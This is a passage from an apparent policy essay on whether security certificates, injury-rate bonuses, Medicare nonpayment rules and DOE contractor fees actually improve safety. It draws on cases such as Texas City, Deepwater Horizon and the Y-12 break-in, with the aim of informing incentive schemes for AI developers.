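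Angst and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing two ways that hospitals adopt security practices. Some hospitals build the practices into daily work, which the researchers call substantive adoption. Others adopt them symbolically, to look responsible to regulators and patients, while the staff carry on as before. For example, a hospital could buy software that records who opens each patient's file but never assign anyone to read the records. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, symbolic adopters failed to prevent breaches with their security systems, and substantive adopters needed time to see a benefit.

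Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by traits such as age, size and the size of their health system. They didn't observe staff at work, so "symbolic" is partly a label for a kind of hospital. They also studied security systems, not certificates, but the finding still bears on certificates because a certifier who checks only that a system exists will pass both kinds of hospital.

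Hospitals with more security systems may also have noticed more of their breaches, which would hide some of the benefit. Suppose certification halves breaches, from 10 to 5 a year per 100 companies. If certified companies notice 80 percent of their breaches and other companies notice 30 percent, the records will show 4 breaches per 100 certified companies and 3 per 100 others, so an effective certificate will appear to do harm. Companies can also choose not to disclose the breaches they notice. Malliouris and Simpson point out that investors may take a new certificate as a sign of an unannounced breach, because earlier research found that companies invest more in security in the year after a breach.

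### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Less trustworthy companies can also be more likely to seek a certificate. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings for more than 500,000 popular websites on a list from a major internet provider. SiteAdvisor, which used automated programs to look for unsafe sites, rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

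Economists call it adverse selection when the people with the most to hide have the most reason to buy. Suppose a seal costs \$1,000 a year. A famous shop gains \$500 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A small honest shop gains \$2,000, and a small dishonest one gains \$5,000, because it would otherwise make few sales. If the certifier barely checks, both small shops buy the seal and the famous one does not. If the certifier makes the dishonest shop give up tricks that earn it \$10,000, only the small honest shop buys the seal.

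If a government adds a \$600 bonus for holding the seal, the famous shop joins too, because its gain rises to \$1,100. The certified group then looks safer on average, even though no website has changed its behaviour. The dishonest shop also collects the bonus unless the certifier stops it.

Edelman (2006), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, blames lax checking and contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements. Certifiers had little reason to be strict because, Edelman notes, they earned a fee for each certificate they issued and nothing for turning an applicant away. Gujarat's auditors had much the same incentive.

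TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that about 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact refutes Edelman's finding, because a certifier can reject one applicant in eight and still pass most of the bad ones. TRUSTe's better objection was that its standards concerned privacy. A site could honour its privacy policy and still offer visitors harmful software, so SiteAdvisor was partly measuring something the seal did not cover. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But his result also held among complex commercial sites alone, and visitors probably took the seal to mean more than a sound privacy policy.

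### Which systems, and on what date

A company seeking an ISO 27001 certificate chooses how much of its organization the auditor will examine, which Özmen and colleagues note can range from one local office to the whole corporation. If a company certifies only its head office and an intruder gets in through a warehouse, a researcher has to decide whether to count that as a breach at a certified company. Counting it makes the certificate look less effective than it was, but leaving it out rewards the company for choosing a narrow scope. Cloud services cause the same problem because, as Such and colleagues observe, a small company's email is only as secure as its provider makes it, however well the company runs its own computers.

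A certificate is also limited because it reflects a company's security on the day of the assessment. The public list from which Such and colleagues drew their 200 flaws contained 10,488 entries for two years, or about 14 new ones a day. A company that had installed every update on the day of its assessment could be exposed a week later. Preparing for an assessment can also make security worse. Butel found evidence that certification takes up the time of the same staff who fix problems, and that employees may be afraid to point out a weakness because it could jeopardize the certification.

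*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis on Cyber Essentials, examined both of these limits in practice. It was motivated by attacks on well-known British organisations that held the certificate at the time. The research included a survey of large organisations, an interview with a former assessor, and a review of every question about scope and controls and every test in the Plus version. It concluded that neither level provides independent assurance and made 17 recommendations.

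Attacks on certified organisations are not strong evidence by themselves that certificates don't work, since no certificate stops every attack. Certifiers make the opposite mistake when they cite breached companies that had no certificate. PECB, which sells audits and certification, discussed a survey of data breaches and stressed that none of the companies had held an ISO 27001 certificate at the time. But few companies held one, only 22,349 worldwide in 2013 by PECB's own figure. Suppose 5 percent of the companies large enough to suffer a record breach were certified and the certificate did nothing. The chance that none of the ten largest breaches would involve a certified company is then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent.

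PECB also says that some of the breached companies had implemented the standard's requirements without being certified. This could count as evidence against the standard, but PECB argues that, without a certifier, nobody can know how well those companies complied. If every breach is attributed to poor compliance, no breach can ever count against the standard.

### A study that would settle it

A convincing study would have to randomize which companies get certified. A government can't easily stop companies from applying, but it could copy the design that Fowlie and colleagues used for home insulation in Michigan and offer a random group of companies free certification and help with the paperwork. Every company in the study would get the same insurance policy and monitoring software, so that both groups would notice and report breaches equally well. The researchers would count all of a company's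 breaches, including those outside the certificate's scope. They would also follow the companies for several years, because the hospitals' gains came late.

The trial would have to be large because recorded breaches are rare. The hospitals in the study by Angst and colleagues had about 2 a year for every 100 hospitals. If a certificate halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming every company in one group gets certified and none in the other does. If the offer raised certification by only 25 percentage points, breaches in the encouraged group would fall from 2 percent to 1.75 percent, and each group would need about 46,000 companies. A trial that size is possible in a country with 5 million eligible organisations, but it would be expensive.

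A smaller study could randomise the outside test instead. The UK government reports 38,591 basic Cyber Essentials certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025. It could give randomly chosen basic applicants a free Plus test and compare their later breaches with those of the other applicants. Because both groups would have chosen to apply, the comparison would not be biased by applicants being more careful than other companies. If the outside test cut breaches by a quarter, about 10,800 companies in each group would be enough to detect the effect. A government could use the result to judge whether independent testing is worth paying for, but not whether the basic certificate works.

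### Which certificates could support a payment

Until somebody runs such a study, the evidence favours short lists of specific technical controls that an outsider can test. Researchers can trace on paper which attacks a firewall or a prompt software update would block, and for software flaws the results match real breaches fairly well. The research on ISO 27001 is mostly about investors and profits. An ISO certificate may still be a sensible condition for applying, since a company that has never listed its systems can hardly protect them, but there is little basis for paying a company more because it has one.

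Among technical certificates, a payer has more reason to trust Plus than the basic version, because an assessor has tested some of the systems. To address the complaints in the thesis, the payer could set the scope to include every system that matters and choose the test dates without warning the company. It could also pay only for controls that the company did not have before, though that would give companies a reason to understate the controls they already had.

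Even a well-run version would pay for stopping fairly unskilled attackers, the only kind Cyber Essentials was designed to stop. An AI developer guarding its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) has to plan for far more capable thieves, and none of these studies measured whether a certificate keeps them out.

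## Bonuses for low injury rates and the injuries that went unreported

An injury is recorded only after somebody reports it, so employers that pay bonuses for low injury rates depend on their workers much as anyone counting security breaches depends on companies to notice and disclose them. The bonus is an outcome payment within a company, and the workers who earn it also supply the evidence for it.

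### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a drum and shot out of its stack into the open air, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2025). The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Occupied trailers stood dangerously close to the unit.

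Most of what we know about the refinery's bonuses comes from the official investigation, CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Cost measures made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses, excluding deaths, per 100 full-time workers. Other measures were getting worse when the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive in July 2004 that this rate was their "best ever".

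| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 | Part of the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other escapes of material | 399 | 607 | No |
| Safety repairs and other promised fixes completed on time | 95% | 79% | Only until 2003 |

Three workers died in accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, but BP still increased the site's bonuses. On 15 March 2005, the refinery's business plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

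The injury rate and the warning could both be accurate because they concern different dangers. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which is about keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes. A refinery with 2,000 workers might have 20 recordable injuries a year. Better boots and handrails could cut that to 14 while corroding pipes raise the yearly chance of a fatal explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20, there would be no explosion and the refinery would report a lower injury rate.

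The injury bonus was a small part of the total bonus and was not the main cause of the explosion. The refinery had cut its capital spending by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and the bonus rewarded cost savings five times as heavily as safety. The injury rate did harm mainly by misleading the people who could have intervened. A BP vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, separately reviewed BP's five American refineries and concluded that these rates had given the company "a false sense of confidence". Under its charter, the panel was not to investigate the causes of the explosion.

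The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, also relied on injury rates. It made only one planned process-safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998. A CSB investigator explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that OSHA concentrated on sites where those rates were high.

The fall in completed fixes is the closest the investigation comes to evidence that bonuses changed behaviour. The refinery's process-safety manager said the completion rate had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the bonus change is only one manager's plausible explanation for the drop.

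According to the 2005 business plan, the site was also "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of the eight earlier incidents involving the drum that overflowed, three appear in no BP database and only two led to a safety investigation. CSB attributes the underreporting to a culture of blame and does not claim that the bonus caused it.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well. Eleven people died, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, by its own statistics.

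Transocean (2011) explained to US securities regulators, at their request, how it calculated the safety part of executives' bonuses. Safety counted for 25 percent of the target bonus, split equally between two measures. The first was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The second scored each incident by how badly it could have ended, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and added up the scores per 200,000 hours.

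| Measure | Target | 2010 result | Payout by formula | Payout awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety overall | | | 115% | 67.4% |

In a year with 11 deaths, the formula paid executives more than their target for safety. At a company whose employees work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 recordable cases. Nine deaths would make up 9 of those cases, each counting the same as a cut that needed stitches. On the severity measure, nine deaths at 30 points each would be 270 of about 7,080 points, or less than 4 percent. The managers responsible for the rig or site where an incident happened proposed its severity score, though the company reviewed their choices.

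The board's pay committee overrode the formula and cancelled the injury half of the safety payout because of the deaths. By my calculation, this lowered executives' bonuses from about 57 to 44.8 percent of target. The chief executive still received \$374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011), and roughly \$140,000 of that was for safety. The committee had been stricter after less famous accidents. It paid nothing for safety after deaths in 2008, and it cancelled the whole bonus after deaths in four regions in 2009.

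Transocean's senior executives later said they would give their 2010 safety bonuses to the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. They did so after an outcry in the press, which a payer can't count on. A rule fixed in advance, such as one that cancels the safety payout after any death, would not have depended on the committee's discretion or on press coverage.

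CSB (2016) concluded that Transocean's bonuses gave too little weight to process safety. Its investigators had said in 2012 that BP and Transocean were tracking worker injury rates when they should have been monitoring the drilling. Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) quotes the agency's chairman on better measures, such as leaks and failed automatic shutoffs, which are leading indicators like those used to rate nuclear plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), Transocean, which had refused to cooperate with the investigation, replied that it was "gratified" by the recognition of its commitment to personal safety, though the agency had criticized the companies for focusing on it.

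### The studies on reporting

In both disasters, the measured injury rate may have been roughly accurate but irrelevant to the danger. Paying for a low rate could create a different problem by leading workers to stop reporting injuries, which would make the rate itself false. Many safety professionals believe this happens, but the research behind that belief is thin.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence on safety incentive schemes in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). It separated rate-based schemes, which reward a low number of reported injuries, from behaviour-based schemes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. From more than 600 abstracts, it kept 26 sound studies, six of them on incentive schemes. Only two examined whether the schemes affected injury reporting, and neither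 found an effect.

Those two studies are weak evidence of safety. Both relied on workers' impressions. One was a survey of nurses in two states about how often colleagues reported injuries. The other covered only behaviour-based schemes, so the nurse survey is the only evidence on the question that matters most here. Three of the other four studies found fewer injuries under some kind of scheme, but none could distinguish a fall in injuries from a fall in reporting. One of the three compared behaviour-based and rate-based schemes. It attributed the improvement to the behaviour-based schemes and found no effect from the rate-based ones.

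GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, and several thought rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide. The case against the schemes in 2012 relied largely on these opinions. Researchers could hardly get stronger evidence without workers' medical records, which they usually cannot obtain.

The schemes were still common. GAO estimated from a survey that 22 percent of American manufacturers had a rate-based scheme in 2010 and 14 percent had a behaviour-based one. Among manufacturers with 250 or more workers, 45 percent had a rate-based scheme. Customers may have encouraged these schemes. Among contract manufacturers, 38 percent of those whose customers had asked to see their injury rates had one, compared with 13 percent of those whose customers had not asked. The samples were small, and big firms are probably more likely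 both to have a scheme and to be asked for their rates. But a firm that wins contracts with a low injury rate would have reason to pressure its workers to keep the rate low.

The best-known later study, *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013), surveyed 1,020 apprentices in three union training programmes. Fewer than half said that workers on their current site reported injuries all or most of the time, and over 30 percent said that workers rarely or almost never did. Reporting was about 50 percent less common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, but prizes and bonuses showed little association with reporting. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it can't show that discipline caused the underreporting. Sites with more injuries might have more of both.

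GAO found a similar pattern in a study of a large retail chain, where drug tests after accidents seemed to discourage workers from reporting small injuries. These results suggest that workers hide injuries more to avoid punishment than to win prizes, although losing a bonus can feel like a punishment.

Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found that American states with low rates of non-fatal construction injuries tended to have high rates of fatal ones. Deaths are hard to hide, and it would be odd if the deadliest building sites also had the fewest minor injuries. Differences in reporting are the most likely explanation, but states differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't involve bonuses.

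To settle the matter, a company with a hundred sites could introduce a rate-based bonus at fifty of them, chosen at random, and a research team could compare each site's injury log with the records of nearby clinics.

### Why a clean record is easy to produce

The recorded number of injuries is the true number $I$ multiplied by the share $\rho$ that workers report:

$$R = \rho I$$

A bonus for fewer recorded injuries rewards a fall in either the number of injuries or the share that workers report. Suppose a factory has 10 injuries a year and workers report 8. After a bonus is introduced they report 5, so recorded injuries fall by 38 percent although nobody is safer. Managers now hear about fewer hazards and fix fewer of them. If injuries rise to 12 the following year and workers report 40 percent, the factory still records about 5. A neighbouring factory that also starts with 8 of its 10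 injuries reported, then cuts injuries to 8 and persuades workers to report them all, still records 8 and earns no bonus.

Team bonuses give workers even more reason to hide injuries. Suppose each of 20 workers gets \$100 if nobody on the crew reports an injury all year. A worker who sprains a wrist in November and reports it loses \$100, which might be worth it to have the injury on record in case it never heals properly. But the report also costs the other 19 workers \$1,900 in total, and they will know who reported it, so the worker has a reason to stay quiet even if the company never asks.

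A supervisor whose bonus depends on the injury count can also keep a case out of the log by driving the worker to a private doctor or finding them light duties. In Gujarat, a factory at least had to find an auditor willing to record a false number. With injury bonuses, the people who gain from a clean record can produce one by not reporting injuries, and an AI developer paid for having few incidents in its own log could do the same.

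OSHA has also rewarded low injury rates. Its Voluntary Protection Programs exempt employers from routine inspections if they have an exemplary safety system and an injury rate below their industry's average in at least one of the last three years. An employer that suppressed injury reports could therefore have qualified for fewer visits from the inspectors best placed to notice the suppression. When OSHA inspectors compared injury logs with medical records at 264 worksites, almost half of the logs contained errors that would have changed the injury rate. Most of the mistakes were minor, and OSHA had not picked the sites to be representative.

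### Hospitals that stopped being paid for infections

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, uses something close to a penalty on bad outcomes. Since October 2008 it has refused to pay hospitals extra for treating certain complications that patients acquire during their stay, including infections from catheters in large veins and in the bladder. Medicare learns of these infections from the hospital's bill, where staff code each diagnosis and mark whether the patient had it on arrival.

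Infection-control staff at hospitals also kept separate records for public-health surveillance, and these records did not determine payment. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used them to study 398 hospitals. Infections had been falling for years before the rule and kept falling at about the same pace afterwards. The rate after the rule was 1.00 times the rate expected from the earlier trend for vein-catheter infections, 1.03 times for bladder-catheter infections, and 0.99 times for a type of pneumonia that the rule did not cover.

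However, Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues (2015) found that hospitals billed for the two kinds of catheter infection less often as soon as the rule took effect. The policy would have looked like a success if Medicare had judged it by the bills alone, but they warned that the drop might reflect changes in coding.

The penalty may have been too small to change patient care. Meddings and colleagues (2012) examined bladder-catheter infections in Michigan and found that the rule reduced payment for only 25 of some 780,000 hospital stays in 2009. Hospitals seldom coded an infection as caused by a catheter, and many of these patients had other conditions that justified the higher payment. A later, tougher scheme took 1 percent of Medicare payments from the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. Sankaran and colleagues (2019) compared hospitals just above and below the cut-off and found no significant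 improvement among the penalized hospitals.

The hospital evidence is much better than the evidence on injury bonuses because it has large samples and a measure outside the payment system. It shows that the payment rule changed the paperwork but had no visible effect on infections. The evidence doesn't establish whether a penalty many times larger would have made patients safer or led hospitals to manipulate their coding more.

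### Paying for reports and fixes

The obvious fix is to reward workers for reporting hazards instead of for having no recorded injuries. In a behaviour-based scheme, a worker who points out a loose railing earns a reward, and nobody loses one when a colleague is hurt. According to GAO, almost 70 percent of manufacturers with such schemes rewarded suggestions for improving safety. The study that separated these schemes from those based on injury rates found fewer injuries under the behaviour-based ones, but the study that looked at whether they affected reporting found no effect.

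Payers can get many reports and still learn little. At the Texas City refinery, staff watched each other work and noted unsafe acts. The programme collected 48,000 observations in 2004, about 130 a day, but they did not typically cover process safety. Counting completed repairs is better, since repairs require someone to do the work, but staff can mark a repair complete without doing it. The CSB found that staff at the refinery had checked off steps in the start-up procedure that they never carried out. The payer therefore needs someone from outside the unit to inspect the repaired equipment.

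Other schemes protect the person who reports. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system, and NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. If the regulator later finds a violation, it generally waives the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, provided that the mistake was not deliberate, no crime or accident was involved, and the person had no violation in the previous five years.

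Here the reporter provides information in exchange for a waived penalty. It matters that NASA is separate from the regulator, because pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. The reports have exposed confusing procedures and badly designed charts. But nobody can calculate an accident rate from them, since reporting is voluntary and one incident may produce three reports or none. Flying also became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the system contributed.

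How managers treat people probably matters more than any single scheme. Of 21 studies of workplace safety culture that GAO reviewed, 16 found benefits from practices such as open communication and serious training. Four looked at injury reporting, and three of those found that workers reported more where the culture was good. Two of those three share an author, and most of the studies relied on small or self-selected groups of workers.

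The last remedy is to use evidence that doesn't depend on workers or managers reporting problems. Clinics and insurers hold records of injuries that an employer's log may omit. A payer can also compare the number of minor injuries with the number of serious ones. If a site records 30 cuts and sprains for every hospital admission one year and 10 the next, either it has become much better at preventing minor injuries or workers have stopped reporting them. For process safety, instruments often record problems automatically. During the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the overfilled tower rose beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and no manager looked at the readings stored on the computer.

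### What American regulators have allowed

OSHA's opinion of rate-based bonuses has changed with the administration. In 2011 it barred employers that offered them from the Voluntary Protection Programs. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20 percent of members there were breaking the new rule. In 2012 OSHA warned that schemes that discourage workers from reporting injuries might violate the law against retaliation.

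A May 2016 rule went further by prohibiting employers from retaliating against workers for reporting an injury. OSHA's explanation of the rule treated the loss of a bonus as possible retaliation. Under that interpretation, an employer could not exclude a worker from a prize draw for injury-free employees because the worker had reported a broken toe. It could still reward people for following safety rules or attending training. The rule also let OSHA act without a worker's complaint, which had previously been required within 30 days.

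In October 2018, under the Trump administration, OSHA issued a memorandum that softened its interpretation of the rule without changing the text. The memorandum permitted rate-based bonuses as long as the employer did not use them to discourage reporting. An employer that withheld a bonus after a reported injury would normally be in compliance if it had taken steps to encourage reporting, such as rewarding workers who identified hazards, training workers in their right to report, or periodically checking whether they were willing to report. OSHA did not require any comparison with medical records, so an employer could comply without finding out whether its injury rate was accurate.

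## Contractor fees at United States nuclear weapons sites

The companies that run America's nuclear weapons sites also earn a bonus that depends partly on safety, but federal officials grade their work instead of counting injuries. The companies operate and guard the sites for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE). The government reimburses their costs, including wages and repairs, and pays them a yearly fee, which is their profit.

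### A fee with a condition attached

Under a plan released by NNSA (2018), the contractor at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, could earn up to \$64.1 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2012. Thirty percent of this was a fixed fee, and the rest depended on performance. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* describes the fee scheme for the same year at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores uranium for weapons. The contractor, B&W Y-12, earned some of its fee for measurable results, such as finishing work on schedule and within budget. Another part depended on officials' grades for everything from security to legal work.

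A separate clause lets the department cut the fee after a serious failure, regardless of the contractor's performance grades. DOE introduced it in 1999, explaining in the Federal Register (1999) that contractors should not compromise safety or other critical areas to meet other objectives. The 2009 version, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2009), makes even the fixed fee depend on whether the contractor complies with the contract's terms on safety and protecting classified information. Under the current text, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), officials first calculate the fee from the contractor's performance, then decide separately whether a failure should reduce it.

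Under DOE's clause, a contractor that neglects safety to meet its production targets can lose the money it earned by meeting them. At BP's Texas City refinery, by contrast, safety counted for 10 percent of the bonus, so managers who neglected it could still collect the other 90 percent. DOE's clause avoids part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem with unmeasured work, because DOE only has to recognise a serious failure rather than measure safety precisely every year.

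### Guards who had seen the attacks

DOE used mock attacks to judge whether the guards at Y-12 could defend the site. On 26 June 2003 the guards, who worked for Wackenhut Services (later WSI), won all four attacks in one exercise. A computer model had predicted that they would decisively lose two. If that meant a one in ten chance of winning each of those two, and a nine in ten chance of winning each of the others, the guards would win all four less than 1 percent of the time. The site's federal manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

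The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched computer simulations of all four mock attacks the day before the test. The order of the attacks was secret, but anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain events which attack was under way. The two guards denied that this had affected their actions. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that the test results were "tainted".

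The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks since the mid-1980s, in which guards learned beforehand which building and wall the attackers would choose, or whether there would be a diversion. Managers reportedly also replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones and kept extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had reportedly tampered with the sensors that register a simulated fatal shot, by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

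The inspectors found no documents to support these accounts, and two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. They said that the company trained guards to defend the site's weakest points, which the exercises also targeted, so a guard could mistake ordinary training for a leak. This explanation is reasonable, and test scores can't show whether it is true. A payer wants guards to prepare for the most likely attacks, but it learns little from a test if they have prepared only for the scheduled attack. It can find out which they have done by testing them with an attack they do not expect.

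Wackenhut helped plan the tests and took part in them. The inspector general recommended that DOE reconsider this arrangement and take the findings into account when setting the company's fee.

### Good grades before the break-in

In fiscal 2011, the year before the break-in, NNSA graded B&W Y-12's operations "Very Good" and praised its "overall strong level of performance" in physical security. According to DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), NNSA took its security ratings from quarterly reports by its local office, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A separate DOE office examined Y-12 in May 2012 and found a high probability that the systems would detect an intruder, but it had looked only at the alarms.

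Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that held the plant's bomb-grade uranium. They splashed blood and spray-painted slogans on it and beat on the wall with a hammer. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

A fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters entered had been out of service for about six months. DOE required contractors to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but B&W Y-12 had classed its cameras as merely "security significant". Staff tested only whether security equipment was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked. One broken feature would probably have exposed the protesters before they reached the building if it had been working, and nobody knew how long ago it had failed.

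The guards made mistakes too. One broke the rules by using a movable camera and didn't notice the protesters in its picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first guard to reach the protesters stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call, and noticed them only when they walked up to surrender.

Federal and company officials received a daily list of broken equipment but never assessed the failures' combined effect. B&W Y-12 also tracked over 400 performance measures without identifying which mattered most. One federal official told the inspectors about an instruction to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they worked. Outcome payments follow a similar principle, but Y-12 could go years without a break-in even if its cameras were broken.

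The grading of an \$85 million security upgrade shows the same weakness. In 2011 NNSA praised the project for making up lost time and being on track to finish on schedule and within budget. B&W Y-12 had moved maintenance technicians onto the installation, so the backlog of repairs grew. In 2012 NNSA graded the project's management "Unsatisfactory", partly because the new system did not meet its users' requirements. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder with a bonus for speed, the contractor had done well on schedule and cost, which were easiest to measure.

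### What the Y-12 contractors lost

B&W Y-12 lost \$12.2 million in fees over the break-in, according to *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 \$12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013). It lost its entire security fee of about \$2.2 million, and NNSA deducted another \$10 million for overall management. NNSA called the deduction a fee adjustment, so it seems to have come from the yearly evaluation rather than the 1999 clause. The company still earned \$35.9 million of the \$60.9 million available.

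The security fee was less than 4 percent of the total, although the government planned to spend about \$150 million on security at Y-12 that year. The deduction was more than four times the security fee, but NNSA set the amount only after the failure, so the company could not have known beforehand how much it was risking.

The contractor's other expensive mistake that year involved a planned uranium-processing building. When the design was reportedly more than 75 percent complete, the contractor's managers told NNSA that the equipment would not fit. They estimated that fixing this would add \$539 million to the cost and 13 months to the schedule. B&W Y-12 lost a total of \$25 million in potential fees in 2012 for all reasons combined, less than 5 percent of the estimated added cost.

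WSI guarded Y-12 under its own contract. After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under B&W Y-12, which announced two months later that it would end WSI's contract, according to Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (2012). But WSI also guarded Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other nearby DOE sites. ExchangeMonitor's *WSI-Oak Ridge Earned 93 Percent of Fee for Second Half* (2014) reports that it received nearly \$1 million there for the same six months, 93 percent of the performance-related fee.

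### The burst waste drum

In February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository 2,150 feet underground in New Mexico, contaminating workers and closing the repository. The National Nuclear Security Administration declared a "first-degree" performance failure, the most serious kind under the contract clause, which includes accidents that cause at least \$2.5 million in damage or clean-up costs. The Los Angeles Times article *Los Alamos lab contractor loses \$57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reported that the contractor, Los Alamos National Security, received \$6.25 million of a possible \$63.4 million. According to *More WIPP Fallout*, a press release from the local watchdog group NukeWatch, the contractor's fixed fee alone would have been about \$17 million, so the cut also took money that did not depend on the year's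 grades.

| Contractor and year | Fee available | Fee lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B&W Y-12, 2012 (break-in only) | \$60.9 million | \$12.2 million | 20% |
| LANS, 2014 | \$63.4 million | \$57 million | 90% |
| Repository contractor, 2014 | about \$8 million | \$7.6 million | 93% |

The figures for 2014 include some money the contractors lost for reasons other than the accident, though the Department of Energy attributed most of LANS's loss to its handling of waste and the effect on the repository. The \$57 million also overstates what the accident cost LANS, because contractors rarely earn the maximum fee. LANS had received \$51.9 million the year before, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2014), so its fee fell by about \$46 million.

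The department first estimated that reopening the repository would cost about \$240 million, not counting a permanent new ventilation system. The two contractors together lost about a quarter of that amount. When a payer can withhold only a contractor's fee, taxpayers cover any damage beyond that fee.

NNSA appears to have based its penalties more on damage than on danger. The protesters stole nothing and nobody was hurt, so Y-12's contractor lost only a fifth of its fee. If NNSA had scored the break-in by how badly it could have ended, as Transocean did with drilling accidents in its second safety measure, the penalty might well have been larger than the one at Los Alamos.

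A larger fee cut after a failure gives the contractor more reason to prevent one. Suppose that at a site with Y-12's fee, keeping cameras in repair lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure from 3 percent to 1 percent. The repairs are worth about \$240,000 a year to the contractor if a failure would cut its fee by 20 percent, and about \$1.1 million if a failure would cut it by 90 percent. The government pays for the repairs, but technicians fixing cameras cannot work on projects that earn fee.

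### Whether the cuts changed anything

Security at Y-12 improved quickly after the break-in. B&W Y-12 replaced detectors, shortened repair times, reduced false alarms and, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 evaluation some excellent ratings but unsatisfactory on security, UPF* (2013), began keeping enough spare parts. But by then NNSA had asked the company to explain why NNSA should not end the contract, and inspectors and reporters were watching the site. The fee is hard to credit for changes that began months before NNSA announced the cut.

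The testing of guards did not improve after the break-in. A month later, a DOE inspector riding with a WSI supervisor found a copy of the next day's written test for guards, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) found that the people who wrote the test had sent it to B&W Y-12 to check for accuracy, because federal officials at the sites often knew too little about guarding to do so. A B&W Y-12 official forwarded it to WSI, where officers passed it around as study material. One of them warned in an email that it would not be a good idea for a guard to "have these in hand during an audit". WSI staff denied any intent to cheat, and the inspector general found no direct evidence of it but doubted their account.

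In fiscal 2014 NNSA cut B&W Y-12's fee again over security problems, and it later proposed a \$240,000 civil penalty for mishandling classified information, according to NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation at Y-12 National Security Complex* (2016). The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that Y-12 had spent more than \$50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate its security and access controls, as POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* recounts.

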